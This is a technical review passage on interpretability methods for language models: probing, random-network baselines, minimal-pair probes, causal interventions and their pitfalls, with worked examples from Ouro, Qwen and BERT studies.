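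Control tasks have drawn criticism, although the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents them as a baseline for probes. Pimentel and colleagues object to penalizing memorization, because much of knowing a language is memorizing words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on random tags drops substantially when the probed network has random weights. The control score therefore depends on the hidden states as well as the probe.

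A probe can have high selectivity for an intermediate quantity that the network hasn't computed. If a hidden state holds only copies of the digits x and y, a linear probe recovers x + y perfectly but can't learn random labels for the 100 pairs of digits, so its selectivity is high even though the network hasn't added x and y.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, evaluated probes by the length of the message needed to transmit the tags, rather than by accuracy. A sender and a receiver both have the hidden states, but only the sender has the tags. The sender transmits the tags in batches. After each batch, both sides train the same probe on everything sent so far and use it to compress the next batch. If the hidden states make the tags easy to learn, the probe becomes useful early and the total message is short.

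On ELMo's first layer, a probe was 97.5% accurate on real tags and 91.9% accurate on random ones, but the random tags took more than five times as many kilobits to transmit (515, compared with 96 for the real tags). Without any probe, transmission took about 5,100 kilobits. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) also takes limited data into account, and shows that its version of mutual information does not obey the data-processing inequality.

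Conditional probing, from Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, is the most useful of these methods for studying intermediates. The researcher chooses a baseline, which is whatever information she doesn't want to give the network credit for. One probe sees only the baseline, and another sees the baseline and the hidden state together:

conditional score = performance(baseline and hidden state) − performance(baseline)

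Hewitt's example is a sentence that uses "record" both as a noun and as a verb. A probe given each word without its context tags 75% of the words correctly, and it gets one use of "record" wrong because it gives both the same tag. A hidden state could contain the part of speech only for words used in an unusual way. A probe given only this hidden state gets 25% right, which looks like a failure. A probe given both the hidden state and the words without context gets 100% right, so the hidden state adds 25 percentage points.

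For ELMo, subtracting the baseline's score from the hidden state's score had given 0.20 bits of usable information about parts of speech in the first layer and 0.16 in the second. The conditional scores are slightly higher, at 0.22 and 0.20. Much of what the second layer seemed to lose was information about the word itself, which the baseline already had.

### Comparison with random networks

Another baseline is an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analyses found regions of its brain that predicted the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers ran many statistical tests without correcting for the number of tests. The paper argues that interpretability has the same problem and others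 that are harder to fix, since its methods often find plausible explanations in networks with random weights.

The proposed remedy is simple. The researcher trains a probe on the real network, then repeats the whole procedure on B copies of the network with new random weights. If k of the copies score at least as well as the real network, the p-value is

p = (1 + k)/(B + 1)

With 100 random copies, of which 3 do as well as the trained network, p is 4/101, or about 0.04.

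The paper's appendix applies this test to three probing tasks, with 100 random networks for each. The first task was to predict from BERT's hidden states whether a film review was positive or negative. Probes on every layer clearly beat guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. When the task was to predict parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers passed the test, and the effects were much smaller than in a comparison with guessing.

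The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using the language model Pythia-160m. The researchers randomized the layers but kept the trained embeddings. A probe on the embeddings alone reached an R-squared of about 0.45, some 100 standard deviations better than guessing. A probe after the last random layer still reached about 0.38. The trained layers did better than the random ones, by about 25 standard deviations at the end of the network. So the trained layers seem to make the coordinates easier to read, but most of what a probe finds there was already present in the embeddings.

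A similar check undermined a result in chemistry. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) probed a network that designs molecules for chemical properties such as drug-likeness. The probe scored 0.586 on the trained network and 0.581 on an untrained copy, and the trained network's advantage was at most 0.036 for any property. *Inside the Loop* (2026) studied transformers that follow a chain of links through several steps. In that study, probes for the intermediate steps stayed within 0.008 of chance on an untrained network. The results probably differ because chemical properties, unlike the third link in a chain, are close to simple combinations of the network's inputs.

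A layer that fails this test may still contain the quantity. The *Dead Salmons* paper shows this for parts of speech, which are largely readable from the embeddings and survive a pass through random layers. If a layer passes, training has made the quantity easier to read, but the network need not have computed it. During training, a network also learns to copy its inputs to where it uses them. For example, a trained network might bring x and y intact to the last position, where a random network would scramble them. A linear probe for x + y would then do much better on the trained network, even if that network never adds the two.

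The paper gives the example of a researcher who shows that a linear probe can read a concept and reports that the network computes it. The researcher's claim is about a different quantity from the one measured. The paper lists this kind of error separately from the deeper problem that several incompatible explanations can fit the same evidence.

### A digit that probes could not find

The clearest evidence on failed probes comes from *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Shalev Merin, 2026), which reports probing for something that had to be easy to find if anything was. The study's main network, Ouro-1.4B, is a looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times, up to four here. Some researchers hope that such a network can use the extra loops to reason without writing anything down. To test this, they probe the last token of the prompt, just before the answer, for the intermediate steps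 of a calculation. When the probe fails to find a step, they may conclude that the network didn't compute it.

Shalev Merin tried the same kind of probe on the last digit of a number given in a school word problem. As is normal in probing studies, Merin tested the probe on kinds of problem it hadn't seen in training. It was right 15% to 23% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. The usual conclusion would be that the digit was hardly present at the last token.

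He then took 77 of the questions and made ten versions of each, identical except for that digit. He did this twice for most questions, with different numbers, which gave 137 families of ten. Within a family, only the digit can cause differences between the hidden states. Before training the probe, he subtracted each family's average hidden state from its ten states. On families from unseen questions, this minimal-pair probe was right 92% to 97% of the time, depending on the loop.

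A simplified example shows why subtracting each question's average helps so much. Suppose one number in the hidden state depends mostly on the question, and changing the digit from 3 to 7 raises it by 2. One question gives 40 and 42, and another gives −15 and −13. A probe can't identify the digit from 42 alone, because 42 could be the high value for one question or the low value for another. After the subtraction, both questions give −1 for a 3 and +1 for a 7. In Ouro-1.4B, the variation among the ten versions of a question was 5% to 7% as large as the variation between questions, and much of the variation between questions lay along the same directions as the variation among versions.

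More training data helped the ordinary probes, but not enough to close the gap. The third column of this table gives the best accuracy of any probe that sees one prompt at a time, after training on 5,249 questions for the two smaller models and 45,249 for the two larger ones:

| Model | Standard probe | Best probe with more data | Minimal pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 0.15–0.23 | 0.36 | 0.92–0.97 |
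| Ouro-2.6B | 0.14–0.17 | 0.31 | 0.72–0.92 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.12–0.14 | 0.19 | 0.75–0.98 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.13–0.27 | 0.52 | 0.58–0.99 |

The two Qwen models are ordinary transformers, so the gap isn't peculiar to looped ones.

A probe's result depends on the range of inputs as much as on the class of probes. When the prompts were bare sums such as "What is 247 plus 580?", a standard probe read the last digit of each number from Ouro-1.4B at the last token with 96% to 100% accuracy. These prompts differ only in their numbers, so little other variation hides the digits. Probing on the two sets of prompts therefore leads to opposite conclusions about whether Ouro-1.4B encodes the digits at the last token.

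The minimal-pair probe's success has a limited meaning because the probe receives ten versions of a question at once, whereas the network's later layers, like an ordinary probe, receive only one. A digit that no probe can extract from a single prompt might be of little use to the network at that position. Shalev Merin describes the minimal-pair probe as a test for presence and does not claim that single prompts can't reveal the digit. The network's own layers have also had far more training than any probe, so they may be able to use information that these probes miss. Whether or not they can, the failure of a standard probe is poor evidence that a quantity is absent.

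It isn't known whether *computed* values in language models are equally hard to find. In small transformers that Shalev Merin trained on a single arithmetic task, a standard probe recovered a computed value about as well as minimal pairs did. But the prompts contained no varied text that could have hidden the value.

### Copies and the copy ceiling

The same experiments also weaken successful probes as evidence that a model uses a quantity. Shalev Merin added an irrelevant sentence to the word problems, such as "Unrelated fact: a nearby park has 43 benches", and varied the number in it. The minimal-pair probe recovered the digit at the last token with 96% to 100% accuracy. When he instead varied a colour word in the sentence, the probe recovered the colour with at least 99% accuracy. Yet changing the irrelevant number almost never changed the first token of Ouro's answer.

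If every token leaves a trace at the position where the answer begins, the inputs to any calculation are there too, and a probe that appears to find a computed sum may be doing the addition itself. To rule this out, Shalev Merin uses a conditional probe with the inputs as its baseline. He trains a linear probe only on a separate code for each input and calls its accuracy the *copy ceiling*. Only a score above this ceiling counts as evidence that the hidden state holds more than copies of the inputs.

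The ceiling depends on the quantity, as a small example with two inputs a and b shows. Each is either 0 or 1.

| a | b | a + b | Is a + b odd? | a·b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | no | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | yes | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | yes | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | no | 1 |

A linear probe on copies of a and b can recover their sum perfectly by giving each a weight of 1. No probe on a hidden state can score higher, so this test can never show that a network has added a and b.

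A linear probe can't use the copies of a and b to tell whether their sum is odd. Raising a from 0 to 1 makes the sum odd when b is 0 and even when b is 1, so no fixed weight for a helps on average. The best-fitting linear probe gives odd and even a probability of 1/2 each and is right half the time. If a linear probe on a hidden state is right 90% of the time, 40 points above the ceiling for the copies, the state must contain something that depends on a and b jointly.

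This is why Shalev Merin's probes predict the last digit of a sum or its remainder after division by 5. Like oddness, these quantities are not weighted sums of the inputs. If a network has computed the sum, the probes should predict them with accuracy above the ceiling.

But a score above the ceiling shows only that the network has combined the inputs in some way. Suppose the hidden state holds a, b and their product a·b, which the network needs for something else. A linear probe can then compute a + b − 2ab, which is 1 when the sum is odd and 0 when it is even, so it would get a perfect score for oddness even though the network never computed whether the sum was odd. A linear probe can compute every function of a and b from these three numbers.

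Hidden states in real networks contain such mixtures. When Ouro-1.4B received bare additions, a probe on the last prompt token read a + b well above its copy ceiling. The same probe read a − b even better, although addition doesn't require a − b, so the result for a + b doesn't show that the model computed the sum in advance.

### Swapping the operation

A network that computes the quantity a problem needs should hold the sum when the problem requires addition and the difference when it requires subtraction. Shalev Merin therefore wrote pairs of word problems that differ only in a phrase. Somebody "gave her" some stickers in one version and "took" them in the other, so the first step is a + b or a − b. If the network held only a generic mixture of a and b, the sum and the difference should be equally readable in both versions.

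He initially compared the probe's accuracy above the copy ceiling. These are the figures for Ouro-1.4B just before it writes the last digit of its answer:

| | Problems that need a + b | Problems that need a − b |
|---|---|---|
| a + b, above its ceiling | 0.207 | 0.078 |
| a − b, above its ceiling | 0.082 | 0.267 |

The needed combination leads by about 0.12 in the first column and 0.19 in the second, an average of 0.157. Averaging removes any fixed bias in the hidden state. For example, a bias toward differences on every problem would reduce the first lead and increase the second by the same amount.

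This version of the test then failed a check on a case with a known answer. Shalev Merin gave Qwen2.5-7B two-step problems of a type used by Kudo and colleagues, in which the model writes the value of b and then uses it. The model gets b right 91% of the time, so it must have computed the value by the token before it writes b. Yet the average lead at that token was only 0.017, below the threshold of 0.05 he had fixed in advance.

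The explanation he found was that the hidden state at that token identified the exact pair of inputs so clearly that a probe could recover any function of them. Even four random functions of the pair could be read with 99% to 100% accuracy. The sum and the difference both scored about as high as possible, so the needed one could not score noticeably higher than the other.

Probe accuracy could also suggest a specific code where none existed. Shalev Merin built artificial hidden states from copies of the inputs, the answer and a generic mixture, with no specific code for the sum or difference. Some of these gave an average lead of 0.14, close to Ouro's 0.157.

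He replaced accuracy with a measure of how much of the hidden state's variance each quantity accounts for. He first removed the variance that separate copies of the inputs can explain. He then grouped the hidden states by the value of a + b, calculated what share of the remaining variance lay between the groups, and did the same for a − b. For example, hidden states might contain a strong signal for a + b and a faint one that identifies the exact pair. A probe could then recover both the sum and the difference perfectly, even though the sum might account for 40% of the remaining variance and the difference for only 3%.

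As before, he averages the lead of the needed combination over the two versions of the problem. He then divides this by the average share of the needed combination, so that the result doesn't depend on the strength of the signal. To choose a threshold for this ratio, he calculated it for 420 sets of artificial states that contained only copies and generic mixtures. The largest ratio was 0.19, and he set the threshold at 0.30. None of 420 new artificial sets reached the threshold.

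The revised test passed two new checks with known answers. The ratio was 0.65 just before Qwen2.5-7B wrote the final answer to the two-step problems, and 0.48 just before Mistral-7B wrote b. Mistral replaced a smaller Qwen model in the second check because the Qwen model solved too few of the problems. Shalev Merin had fixed the statistic before seeing any of these results, so the replacement is only a minor concern.

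The test gave no clear result three tokens before the models wrote b, so a negative result away from the point where a value is needed is weak evidence that the value is absent. In small transformers trained from scratch, the test gave a positive result wherever a computed value was readable, even at positions where the network did not use it. It also gave one false positive in 270 artificial cases in those transformers. A positive result is therefore evidence that a hidden state holds the combination the problem calls for, but not that the network uses it at that position.

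### An unwritten sum in Ouro-1.4B

Shalev Merin then applied the revised test to Ouro-1.4B. In one of his problems, Maya has 30 stickers, gets 30 more and uses 13 on a card. The answer is a + b − c, here 30 + 30 − 13 = 47, and the network never writes the intermediate sum a + b. He read the hidden states at the first digit of the answer, where the network is about to produce the last digit.

After removing the contributions of a, b, c and the answer's last digit, he found these shares of the remaining variance:

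| | Problems that need a + b | Problems that need a − b |
|---|---|---|
| Share explained by a + b | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Share explained by a − b | 0.4% | 0.8% |

Random functions of the inputs explained about 0.1%. The ratio was 0.63, above the threshold of 0.30. When he also removed the effect of carrying and borrowing between digits, the ratio fell to 0.57, still above the threshold of 0.25 that he recalculated for this design. The result was unclear at the last token of the prompt, before the answer begins.

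So Ouro-1.4B appears to hold a quantity that follows the operation in the problem, and neither copies nor the generic mixtures he tried explain it. But the signal is tiny compared with the corresponding shares in Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, which were 11% and 15% when those models were about to write a value. The lead of a + b over a − b in the first column is also small, and fell to 0.1 percentage points after the correction for carrying. The artificial mixtures may not resemble those in real networks closely enough for such small differences to be decisive.

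Even if the signal is real, the quantity may not be an intermediate. Maya ends up with a + b − c = 47 stickers, where c = 13, so the sum a + b = 60 equals the answer plus c. A network could reach 47 by some other route and still contain this sum if its hidden state mixed the answer with a copy of c. Removing separate copies of the answer and c doesn't remove their sum. Changing the operation so that the answer is a − b − c doesn't help either, because the intermediate a − b also equals the answer plus c.

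The order in which the intermediate and the answer became readable did not separate the two explanations. In an earlier version of the experiment, a + b and the answer's last digit were about equally readable after the first loop, and the answer was more readable after the second. Shalev Merin also trained 18 small transformers on similar problems and probed them throughout training. None of them showed a signal for the intermediate before it had begun to represent the answer.

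He also looked at an earlier point in the problem, the end of the sentence that gives b. At that point the network has not yet read c, so it can't have computed the answer. The revised test gave no clear result. He added artificial signals of known strength and estimated that the test would probably have detected a running total as strong as the later signal. The network may still compute a + b after reading c, or hold it somewhere else.

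The same ambiguity arises in any network that computes Y = g(X, I) if different values of the intermediate I always give different answers Y for the same input X. The intermediate can then be calculated from the input and the answer. For example, a slope is the answer divided by the last x. Once the network has formed its answer, a probe that finds the intermediate may be reading a mixture of the answer and the input.

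A question whose answer doesn't determine the total would avoid this. For example, if the problem asked only whether Maya has enough stickers to give one to each of 13 friends, the answer "yes" would mean only that she has at least 13. If a hidden state still contained the exact total, that total could not have come from the answer.

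## Whether the network uses the quantity

Even if Ouro-1.4B did compute the total of Maya's stickers, its answer might not depend on that total. By the earlier definition, the network uses the total only if it outputs g(X, I′) when an experimenter changes the intermediate I to I′.

If the network uses a quantity, editing that quantity should change the output to the value the computation predicts. For example, the line through the origin and (2, 6) has a slope of 3, so the answer at x = 5 is 15. Raising the slope to 4 should change the answer to 20. If the answer becomes 17 instead, the edit has changed something that affects the output, but this is poor evidence that the network multiplies by the slope.

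### Properties the task does not need

*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) gave early evidence that networks encode information their task doesn't require. The researchers trained networks to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For one experiment, they selected 69,652 pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the classification. They also trained the same networks on an equally large sample of the ordinary data, then probed both versions for tense. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. In a typical network, the probe was right 82.8% of the time when the network had been trained on past-tense pairs and 82.9% when it had been trained on ordinary data. The results were similar when they probed for whether subjects and objects were singular or plural.

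Much of this information came from word vectors already trained on a large body of text. When the same network started with random word vectors instead, the probe's accuracy fell to about 63%, again with almost no difference between the two training sets. Ravichander and colleagues also built an artificial task in which the network only had to compare the first letters of two strings. They inserted the letter c at random into half the strings, and a probe still identified which strings contained it with accuracy well above chance.

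The automatic tense labels matched an existing set of labels only 89% of the time, so some present-tense sentences probably remained in the past-tense data. This is unlikely to explain why the two versions scored the same. The experiment shows only that a network can encode tense when its task doesn't require it, and doesn't test what the network would do if somebody changed that encoding.

### Removing a property

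In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) intervened by deleting a property from BERT's hidden states. They trained a linear probe for the property, removed the directions it used, and repeated this with new probes until a probe did no better than always guessing the most common label. They then passed the edited states to the part of BERT that predicts words. Removing any directions might harm the predictions, so they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison.

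| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed parts of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad parts of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Starts of phrases | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
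| Ends of phrases | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The network's accuracy was about 94% before anything was removed. A probe could read phrase boundaries well, yet removing them did not lower the network's accuracy. Removing broad parts of speech lowered it by 32 percentage points, compared with 4 for removing random directions. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removal lowered the network's accuracy, though six properties are too few to establish much.

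The result for grammatical relations is close to meaningless, because removing 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's hidden states destroys nearly everything. As a check, Elazar and colleagues gave the true labels back to the network and retrained its output layer. This restored accuracy to 97% for broad parts of speech but only to 74% for grammatical relations, so removing grammatical relations must also have removed other information.

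The figures in the table also come from an easy version of the task, in which BERT's input included the word it had to predict. When the word was hidden, accuracy was 57.7% with nothing removed. Removing information about where phrases end lowered it to 56.2%, and removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%, so phrase boundaries may matter slightly after all. Elazar and colleagues suggest that they may matter more in earlier layers.

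Amnesic probing does not meet the definition of use because deleting a quantity does not give it a new value I′. We can predict only that the network will do worse. A closer test would change the part of speech from noun to verb and check whether BERT then predicts verbs.

### Steering the output

Later methods set a property to a chosen value. In *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026), Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues judge such an intervention by its completeness (whether the property changed as intended) and its selectivity (whether other properties stayed the same). They combine the two scores with a harmonic mean, which penalizes imbalance. For example, a completeness of 0.9 and a selectivity of 0.5 give 0.64, compared with an ordinary average of 0.7.

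They point out that an edit based on a probe may not match how the model itself encodes the quantity, because the probe learns its own boundary between, say, singular and plural. Their method therefore uses no probe. It calculates which change to the hidden state would most increase the model's score for "are" relative to "is". By their combined measure, this method was more reliable than earlier ones in Llama 3 8B and Pythia-70M.

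However, the method is close to circular as a test of use. At the last layer, the best direction is the output weights for "are" minus those for "is". If these weights are (1, 2) and (1, 0), the direction is (0, 2), and adding it to the hidden state raises the score of "are" by 4 and leaves that of "is" unchanged. This would work even in a model that did not represent whether the subject was plural. It shows that the experimenter can steer the output, which is often useful, but not that the model uses the property.

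Experiments on latent reasoning show how much the choice of intervention matters. Before answering, the models in these experiments feed a hidden state back in as their next input several times, instead of writing out their steps. Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, compared several edits to these states:

- Removing all of them changed 10.7% of the answers.
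- A small edit calculated to make the correct answer more likely changed 24.1%.
- Replacing them with the states from another problem changed 2.5%. Replacing a written chain of reasoning in the same way changed 95%.

Chang and colleagues conclude that the latent states carry a reasoning plan that transfers between problems. The results make this doubtful, because transplanting latent states from one problem into another hardly ever changed the answer, and none of the other edits to latent states tests whether they carry the other problem's plan.

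In a similar experiment, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) set one latent step at a time to zero (*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*). In several models, this changed 10% to 20% or more of the answers to school mathematics problems. The figure includes any change to an answer, so the experiment shows that a step affects the output but not what the step contains.

### A country the model never names

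Shalev Merin's experiment comes much closer to the definition. He gave Qwen2.5-7B three worked examples and then a prompt such as "The capital of the country where the city of Lyon is located is". The model answers with the capital and never writes the country. If it uses the country as an intermediate, replacing France with Japan inside the network should change the answer from Paris to Tokyo.

He first replaced the whole hidden state at one token with the state from a prompt about a city in another country. The table compares how often this gave the other country's capital with how often a simple readout could identify the country:

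| After layer | Country readable at the city's token | Answer changed | Country readable at the last token | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 54% | 82–84% | 25% | 0–5% |
| 12 | 94–96% | 82–84% | 92–100% | 0–5% |
| 20 | 94–96% | 58% | 92–100% | 0–5% |
| 24 | 94–96% | 0% | 92–100% | 100% |

A probe can read the country almost perfectly at both the city's token and the last token from layer 12 onwards. Through layer 20, however, the answer depends on the city's token and hardly at all on the last one. By layer 24, the model has computed the capital and represents it at the last token. The answer no longer depends on the city's token, although a probe can still read the country there.

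Replacing a whole state also replaces everything else it holds, including the city's name. Shalev Merin therefore repeated the experiment with only 24 directions, obtained by averaging the hidden states for each of 25 countries. He removed the part of these directions that the tokens of the city's name could account for, then swapped the rest after layers 8, 12 and 16. Across 1,038 prompts, swapping at the city's token made the network give the other country's capital 79% of the time. Replacing the whole state at these layers did so 85% of the time, and swapping random directions or those of the city's name never did. At the last token, none of the swaps changed the answer.

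This is strong evidence that the network uses something at the city's token that distinguishes countries, but weaker evidence that this something is the country. Each country has one capital, so a model that went straight from Lyon to Paris at the city's token could give the same results. Asking for the country's currency after the same swap would help to distinguish these two explanations.

### Sub-answers before a chain of thought

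The same methods bear on a dispute about when language models do their arithmetic. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, gave models problems such as

A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?

The models wrote a chain of thought that repeated the equations, worked out the sub-answer B = 5, and then gave A = 6. The question is whether a model has already computed B before it starts to write. If it has, the written steps might be there for the reader rather than used to calculate the answer.

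Kudo and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for each token, layer and variable, using 10,000 problems. They counted a value as computed once a probe read it with more than 90% accuracy. In Qwen2.5-7B, the best probe before the chain read B correctly 50.5% of the time and A 17.9% of the time. During the chain, both figures rose to at least 97%. The pattern was the same in eight other models, and Kudo and colleagues conclude that models compute the sub-answers while writing the chain.

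They also replaced hidden states in Qwen2.5-7B with those from another problem. This often changed the final answer when the replaced states were in the later part of the chain, but had little effect when they were in the original question.

Neither result shows that the model hadn't computed B earlier. A probe that is right half the time has detected some information about B, and even a failed probe would be only weak evidence that B was absent. The intervention is inconclusive because the chain repeats "B = 2 + 3", so the model can compute B from its own text. If it does, changing an earlier value of B would not affect the answer, even if that value existed.

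Another of their results does support their view. In a version of the task with an extra equation, the answer required B but not C. Before the chain, the probes read B with 47.7% accuracy and C with 43.7%. If the early signal for B were a first step towards the answer, the difference would probably be larger.

Shalev Merin retested the claim in Qwen2.5-7B. His version of the probe did somewhat better before the written chain, at 64% for B and 32% for A. He agrees that interventions can't settle the question when the model writes a chain, so he also made it answer directly, which leaves it no text of its own from which to recover B. It answered 69% of random problems correctly this way.

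He chose pairs of problems with the same answer but different values of B, such as these:

| | First problem | Second problem |
|---|---|---|
| Equations | A = 1 + B, B = 3 + 2 | A = 2 + B, B = 2 + 2 |
| Sub-answer B | 5 | 4 |
| Answer A | 6 | 6 |

If the model carries B forward and adds it at the end, putting the second problem's B into the first should give 1 + 4 = 5. Neither problem's own answer is 5, so a 5 can't come from copying a finished answer.

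Five tokens lie between B's equation and the position where the model produces its answer. Shalev Merin replaced the whole hidden state at all five, after every layer, with the states from the other problem. The model then gave the predicted answer in 0.3% of 1,000 pairs that differed in the first digit of B's equation and 0.2% of 1,000 pairs that differed in the second. When the states at the differing digit were replaced instead, the model gave that answer in 90% and 88% of pairs. The model therefore doesn't seem to carry B as a separate value past the equation. It mostly goes back to the original digits, which continue to affect the answer until about layer 23 of 28.

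But pairs with equal answers can't show whether the model carries a finished answer forward, because replacing a 6 with a 6 changes nothing. Shalev Merin therefore repeated the test on pairs with different answers. Replacing the five tokens gave the other problem's answer in about 8% of pairs, between the thresholds he had set in advance for a negative result (below 2%) and a positive one (at least 10%).

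A later analysis traced most of the 8% to the equals sign in "A =", the last of the five tokens. That token may hold a weak version of the answer, or copies of the digits that the model combines with the number in the first equation. It also comes so late that the model has arguably already begun its answer.

For direct answers, the retest supports the claim that the model doesn't work out B when it reads B's equation and carry it forward by itself. This evidence covers one model, on single-digit problems that it solves correctly. The original probing evidence couldn't have established the claim. A probe read B with 58% accuracy at the last token of the question, yet replacing the whole state there had no effect on the answer. It remains unknown what the model computes before a written chain.

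### Pathways that ordinary inputs leave inactive

A successful intervention can also mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that swapping part of a hidden state can produce exactly the predicted output through a pathway the network doesn't normally use.

Suppose a hidden state has two numbers. The first is 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, but later layers ignore it. The second is always 0, but if it were positive, a later layer would produce a plural verb. The network normally gets the subject's number from somewhere else. An experimenter now swaps the part of the state that lies along the diagonal direction (1, 1), taking it from a plural sentence and putting it into a singular one:

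(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The second number is now 1, and the verb becomes plural. This happens because the first number differs between the two sentences, and the swap carries that difference into the second number, which is the same in both sentences but affects the output. The swap is therefore misleading evidence that the network represents the subject's number along the diagonal.

Makelov and colleagues found a case like this in a language model, in an MLP layer that earlier work had judged nearly irrelevant to the task. They expect such cases to be common inside MLP layers, where many directions have no effect on the next step, and less common in the residual stream.

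Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the definition of an illusion is too broad because it also covers intuitive and desirable explanations. They attribute the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their interventions.

The definition is open to dispute because one could also describe the state in this example by its positions along two diagonals, (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both positions change with the subject's number, and their effects on the verb cancel out. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that this description is mathematically equivalent, but find it implausible that so many layers would contain signals that cancel perfectly.

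The choice of description matters less than it seems for the question of use, because under either description this state contributes nothing to the verb on ordinary inputs. To check this, we can replace the *whole* state of the singular sentence with that of the plural one, which gives (1, 0) and doesn't change the verb. If replacing part of a state changes the output but replacing the whole state doesn't, the experimenter has probably activated a dormant pathway. The country experiment passes this check, since replacing the whole state had a slightly larger effect than replacing only the selected directions.

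*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) measured how easily researchers could be misled. Liu and Chen added hidden pathways to four language models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. The pathways were inactive on every test sentence, so the models behaved as before. Liu and Chen could switch the pathways off to see which interventions depended on them. They used a search procedure that learns which direction to swap and rewards swaps that produce the predicted output.

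In one task, the models had to continue sentences such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". With three of the four kinds of planted pathway, 81% to 100% of the successful swaps got most of their effect from the pathway. With the fourth kind, in which every neuron stayed within its normal range, the share was 6% to 25%. When the models had to choose between "is" and "are", the search's successes mostly did not rely on the planted pathways in GPT-2 small, but 38% to 76% of them did in Qwen2.5-7B.

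These pathways were strong by design, so the figures don't measure how often such pathways arise by themselves. But they show that a high interchange-intervention accuracy is weak evidence when a search has chosen the direction. In GPT-2 small, penalizing directions that caused unusual activity in later layers during the search cut the share of misleading successes in the pronoun task from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%.

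### Unnatural hidden states

A more general worry is that an intervention may put the network into a state no input could produce. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that this happens easily. Suppose all natural states lie within a circle of radius 1, and two of them are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Combining the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. The same thing eventually happens with almost any other shape. The paper also reports unnatural states in practice with three common methods of intervention.

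But this alone doesn't discredit an intervention, because testing for an intermediate requires pairs of X and I′ that ordinary inputs never produce. That is why the impossible Othello boards were valuable evidence.

Grant and colleagues distinguish harmless from "pernicious" divergence. A change of any size is harmless if it is in a direction that later layers ignore, but a change that activates a hidden pathway is pernicious, at least if the researcher wants to know how the network normally works. A hidden pathway may not matter if the claim is only that a certain direction can control the output.

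Liu and Chen tested whether the pernicious cases can be identified by their distance from the nearest natural state. Among successful interventions in their altered models, they calculated how often one that relied on a planted pathway was farther away than a genuine one. Guessing would give 50%, but in the pronoun task the figure was only 21% to 46%, so the misleading interventions tended to be *closer* to natural states. Liu and Chen suggest that the planted pathways let small edits change the decision, while genuine successes often need larger ones.

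One proposed test repeats the intervention but keeps every neuron in the later MLP layers within the range it shows on ordinary inputs with the same output. If the new answer depended on unusual activity, most of the evidence for that answer should disappear. The test ranked a misleading success above a genuine one 82% to 100% of the time when a planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. When each neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unnatural, it did so 39% to 70% of the time in the three larger models.

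Liu and Chen also applied the test to the unaltered models. At most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended heavily on out-of-range activity. This is limited reassurance, because with the same cut-off the test had detected 80% to 94% of misleading successes of the first type but at most 2.6% of the second.

They did find some suspicious cases when they excluded from the search the directions most likely to carry the real signal. In Qwen2.5-7B, 49 of the 154 successes in choosing between "is" and "are" relied on out-of-range activity. In Pythia-6.9B, a similar search succeeded 2,232 times across three tasks, and none of those successes relied on such activity. Most likely, the real signal extends beyond the excluded directions, which fits the view of Wu and colleagues that what looks like an illusion may be genuine.

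### Backup pathways

The opposite error is to conclude that a network doesn't use a quantity when it does. Suppose a network stores the slope in two places and uses the average. If an experimenter changes only one copy from 3 to 4, the network multiplies 5 by 3.5 and outputs 17.5 instead of the predicted 20. If the network instead uses only the unchanged copy, the output stays at 15.

A network may also compensate for the edit. Makelov and colleagues cite McGrath and colleagues, who found backup components in language models that are normally inactive but take over when an experimenter disables another component. Later layers can also recompute the quantity.

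Editing a quantity that the network uses can have little effect if later computation undoes the edit, as later loops did in Ouro-1.4B. Shalev Merin replaced the values along the directions that encode the last digit of the model's answer with those from another problem. When he did this once, after the first loop, the written digit changed to the other problem's in only 0.9% of pairs. When he did it at the end of each of the first three loops, the digit changed in 91% of pairs.

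The remedy is to change every place where the quantity could be, as in the test that replaced all five tokens at every layer. This makes a negative result more convincing, but it also replaces so much else that a positive result is less informative. It makes sense to start with a broad replacement and narrow it only if it works.

### When a null result counts

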